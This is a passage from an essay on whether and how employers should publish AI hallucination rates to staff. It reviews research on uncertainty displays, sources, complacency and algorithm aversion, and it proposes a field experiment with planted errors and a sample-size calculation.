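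**Expressed uncertainty** can prompt employees to check a particular answer. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested its effects using medical questions and an AI search engine, comparing first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but...") with impersonal doubt. According to Warren and colleagues, the doubt affected both reliance and trust, but people were very sensitive to the wording.

How uncertainty is displayed also affects how people check answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw uncertainty for the whole answer reported using its links more than those who saw it for each relationship the answer described. With the whole-answer display, they also did more outside checking when the answer was wrong than when it was right, as the fifth premise requires. This pattern can occur only if the displayed uncertainty is higher for wrong answers, so an employer should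 test that before showing it to staff.

Sources make answers easier to check. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on incorrect answers when the answers came with sources. Explanations without sources increased reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared retrieved passages with a model's explanations as ways to help people judge answers drawn from a PDF. Both made checking more efficient without reducing accuracy. But explanations increased reliance on the tool, while passages reduced it and tended to make people rely on it too little.

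For office work where errors could have serious consequences, showing passages from the document is the safer choice. The passages should appear next to the answer because people often don't open links. Sources help less when they look right but don't support the claim, which was true of many sources in the tests of legal and research questions.

Visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on incorrect answers in the same 2025 experiment. Employees can check for inconsistencies by asking the same question twice in separate conversations. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one birthday, so anyone who asked more than once would have had reason to doubt it. Two matching answers are less informative, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

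### Complacency and abandonment

Some people worry that a low published rate will make employees careless. Yin's results lend this some support, because people followed identical predictions more often when the stated accuracy was high. One of Warren's interviewees said that a very confident answer would mean the system had "double-checked", so she would not need to. Blanchard and colleagues say that marketing can also lead users to treat a tool's output as already checked.

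However, checking less is sometimes the right choice. Suppose an employee believes that 10% of outputs are wrong and checks 60 in every 100, then learns that the rate is 4% and checks only 20. At five minutes a check, she saves 200 minutes. If each check catches 80% of errors, an average of 1.28 more errors per 100 outputs get through. If each error wastes 120 minutes, those errors waste about 154 minutes, so she is better off. If each wastes 600 minutes, they waste 768, and she should have kept checking 60, even though her belief about the rate is just as accurate.

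A low rate is therefore dangerous mainly where errors have serious consequences, and an employer that publishes one should also tell staff which outputs they must always check. People do adjust to the stakes a little without being told. Warren's participants rated medical answers as less accurate (3.60) than those on gardening (3.73) or physics (3.75), and 39% of people in the team's separate survey of 1,000 AI users said that high stakes prompted them to verify.

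The opposite worry is that a high rate will make employees give up a useful tool. The main evidence is Dietvorst's experiments, in which most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. Dan Adika, the chief executive of WalkMe, which sells software to help companies adopt AI, gave his opinion that people would focus on an AI's 1% error rate even if humans were wrong 10% of the time (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit*).

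But Dietvorst and colleagues made people choose between all of the model's forecasts and all of their own, whereas an employee can correct part of a draft and keep the rest. The follow-up research, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), found that people were more willing to rely on an algorithm if they could slightly adjust its forecasts, according to Yin and colleagues' summary.

Surveys don't suggest that people readily abandon AI tools that disappoint them. In a WalkMe survey of 2,037 US workers that Lichtenberg reports, 90% felt confident using AI, although only 24.6% said it worked on the first try. Software developers also used AI more as their trust in it fell. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of 192 people, users described adjusting their trust to the context. These sources may miss people who stopped using AI, and none shows how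 employees react to a published hallucination rate.

Employees can also be right to stop using the tool for one kind of task, if errors there have serious consequences and checks miss too many of them. A single overall rate makes them more likely to stop using it for the wrong tasks. Someone who hears that the tool is wrong 12% of the time may stop using it for emails, even though it is rarely wrong there and the 12% mostly reflects errors in data analysis.

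### Laboratory evidence and workplace evidence

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short experiments in which participants had no stake in the work. Yin and Dietvorst studied statistical predictions. The language-model experiments tested warnings, labels and other cues, and usually included far more errors than a good tool makes. Ashktorab's participants were employees using real company documents, but in a half-hour online study.

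Blanchard and colleagues call field studies of these tools rare. Their summary table lists 18 studies and describes none as giving employees a measured hallucination rate and then tracking their use of the tool. The only study labelled a field experiment varied the training that Boston Consulting Group consultants received in how to write prompts. The British government trials recorded what employees used Copilot for and how satisfied they were, but did not test the effect of publishing a rate. An employer that publishes one today is making a reasonable guess that it will calibrate employees' trust.

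### A field experiment that would test the argument

A large employer could test the guess with three groups of teams, all using the same tool:

- **Notice:** staff see the usual warning that the tool can make mistakes.
- **Overall rate:** staff also see one rate for all their work, written as a frequency.
- **Task rates:** staff see a separate frequency for each kind of task instead, such as meeting summaries and data analyses.

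The employer should assign whole teams at random, because colleagues who sit together will share the figures. Before the trial, experts would audit a random sample of outputs to measure the rates, and the employer would spend a month recording how each person works. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that differences between individuals explained much of the variation in reliance, so comparing each employee with her own earlier behaviour would make the results more precise.

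The trial needs to measure each premise separately. If it recorded only how many errors reached finished work, a disappointing result would not show which premise was wrong.

| Premise | Measure | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The rate applies | Expert audit of outputs during the trial | The audited rates are close to the published ones |
| Staff understand it | A question about what the figure means | Most staff choose the right meaning |
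| It changes belief | Staff estimate, before and after, how many of 100 outputs of each kind contain an error | Estimates move towards the audited rates |
| Belief changes checking | Logs of sources opened and time spent on each output | Staff check more where the rate is high |
| Checking finds the errors | Planted errors corrected, per hour of checking | More than in the notice group |

The employer would measure over-reliance by the share of planted errors that survived into employees' final versions, and under-reliance by how often they rejected or redid outputs that experts had confirmed were sound.

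The logs have to include both the tool's text and the employee's final version so that researchers can compare them. Counting clicks on a copy button would miss some uses of the text, because Ashktorab and colleagues found that people never pressed the button in 45 of the 142 tasks where they used the suggested text. The trial also needs planted errors, because opening a source doesn't prove that an employee read it.

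Suppose staff in the notice group correct 30% of planted errors, and the employer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%. If every planted error were independent, it would need about 353 in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

Members of a team have similar habits, so the trial needs more planted errors than that. With 30 planted errors per team and a correlation of 0.05 within teams, the employer should multiply the number by 1 + 29 × 0.05, or 2.45. That gives about 865 planted errors, or 29 teams, in each group. With ten people per team, the trial would involve 870 employees, who would each receive three planted errors.

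If each person receives 150 outputs during the trial, three planted errors would raise a true rate of 4% to about 6%. The published figures must include the planted errors. Otherwise, an employee who had correctly judged the tool's reliability would appear to trust it too little.

All three groups should have the same button for reporting errors. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who corrected a system's mistakes trusted it less than people who only watched, whether or not the system became more accurate. If only the groups that saw a rate had the button, the employer could mistake the button's effect for the rate's.

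The trial should last at least three months so that the employer can compare the first month with the last. In Yin's experiments the stated figure lost most of its influence after 20 predictions, and an office worker may see that many outputs in a week. Half of the teams in each rate group could receive new audit results every month, while the other half saw only the original figure. If checking declined only among the teams that saw just the original figure, the employer would know that it had to keep measuring and publishing the rate.
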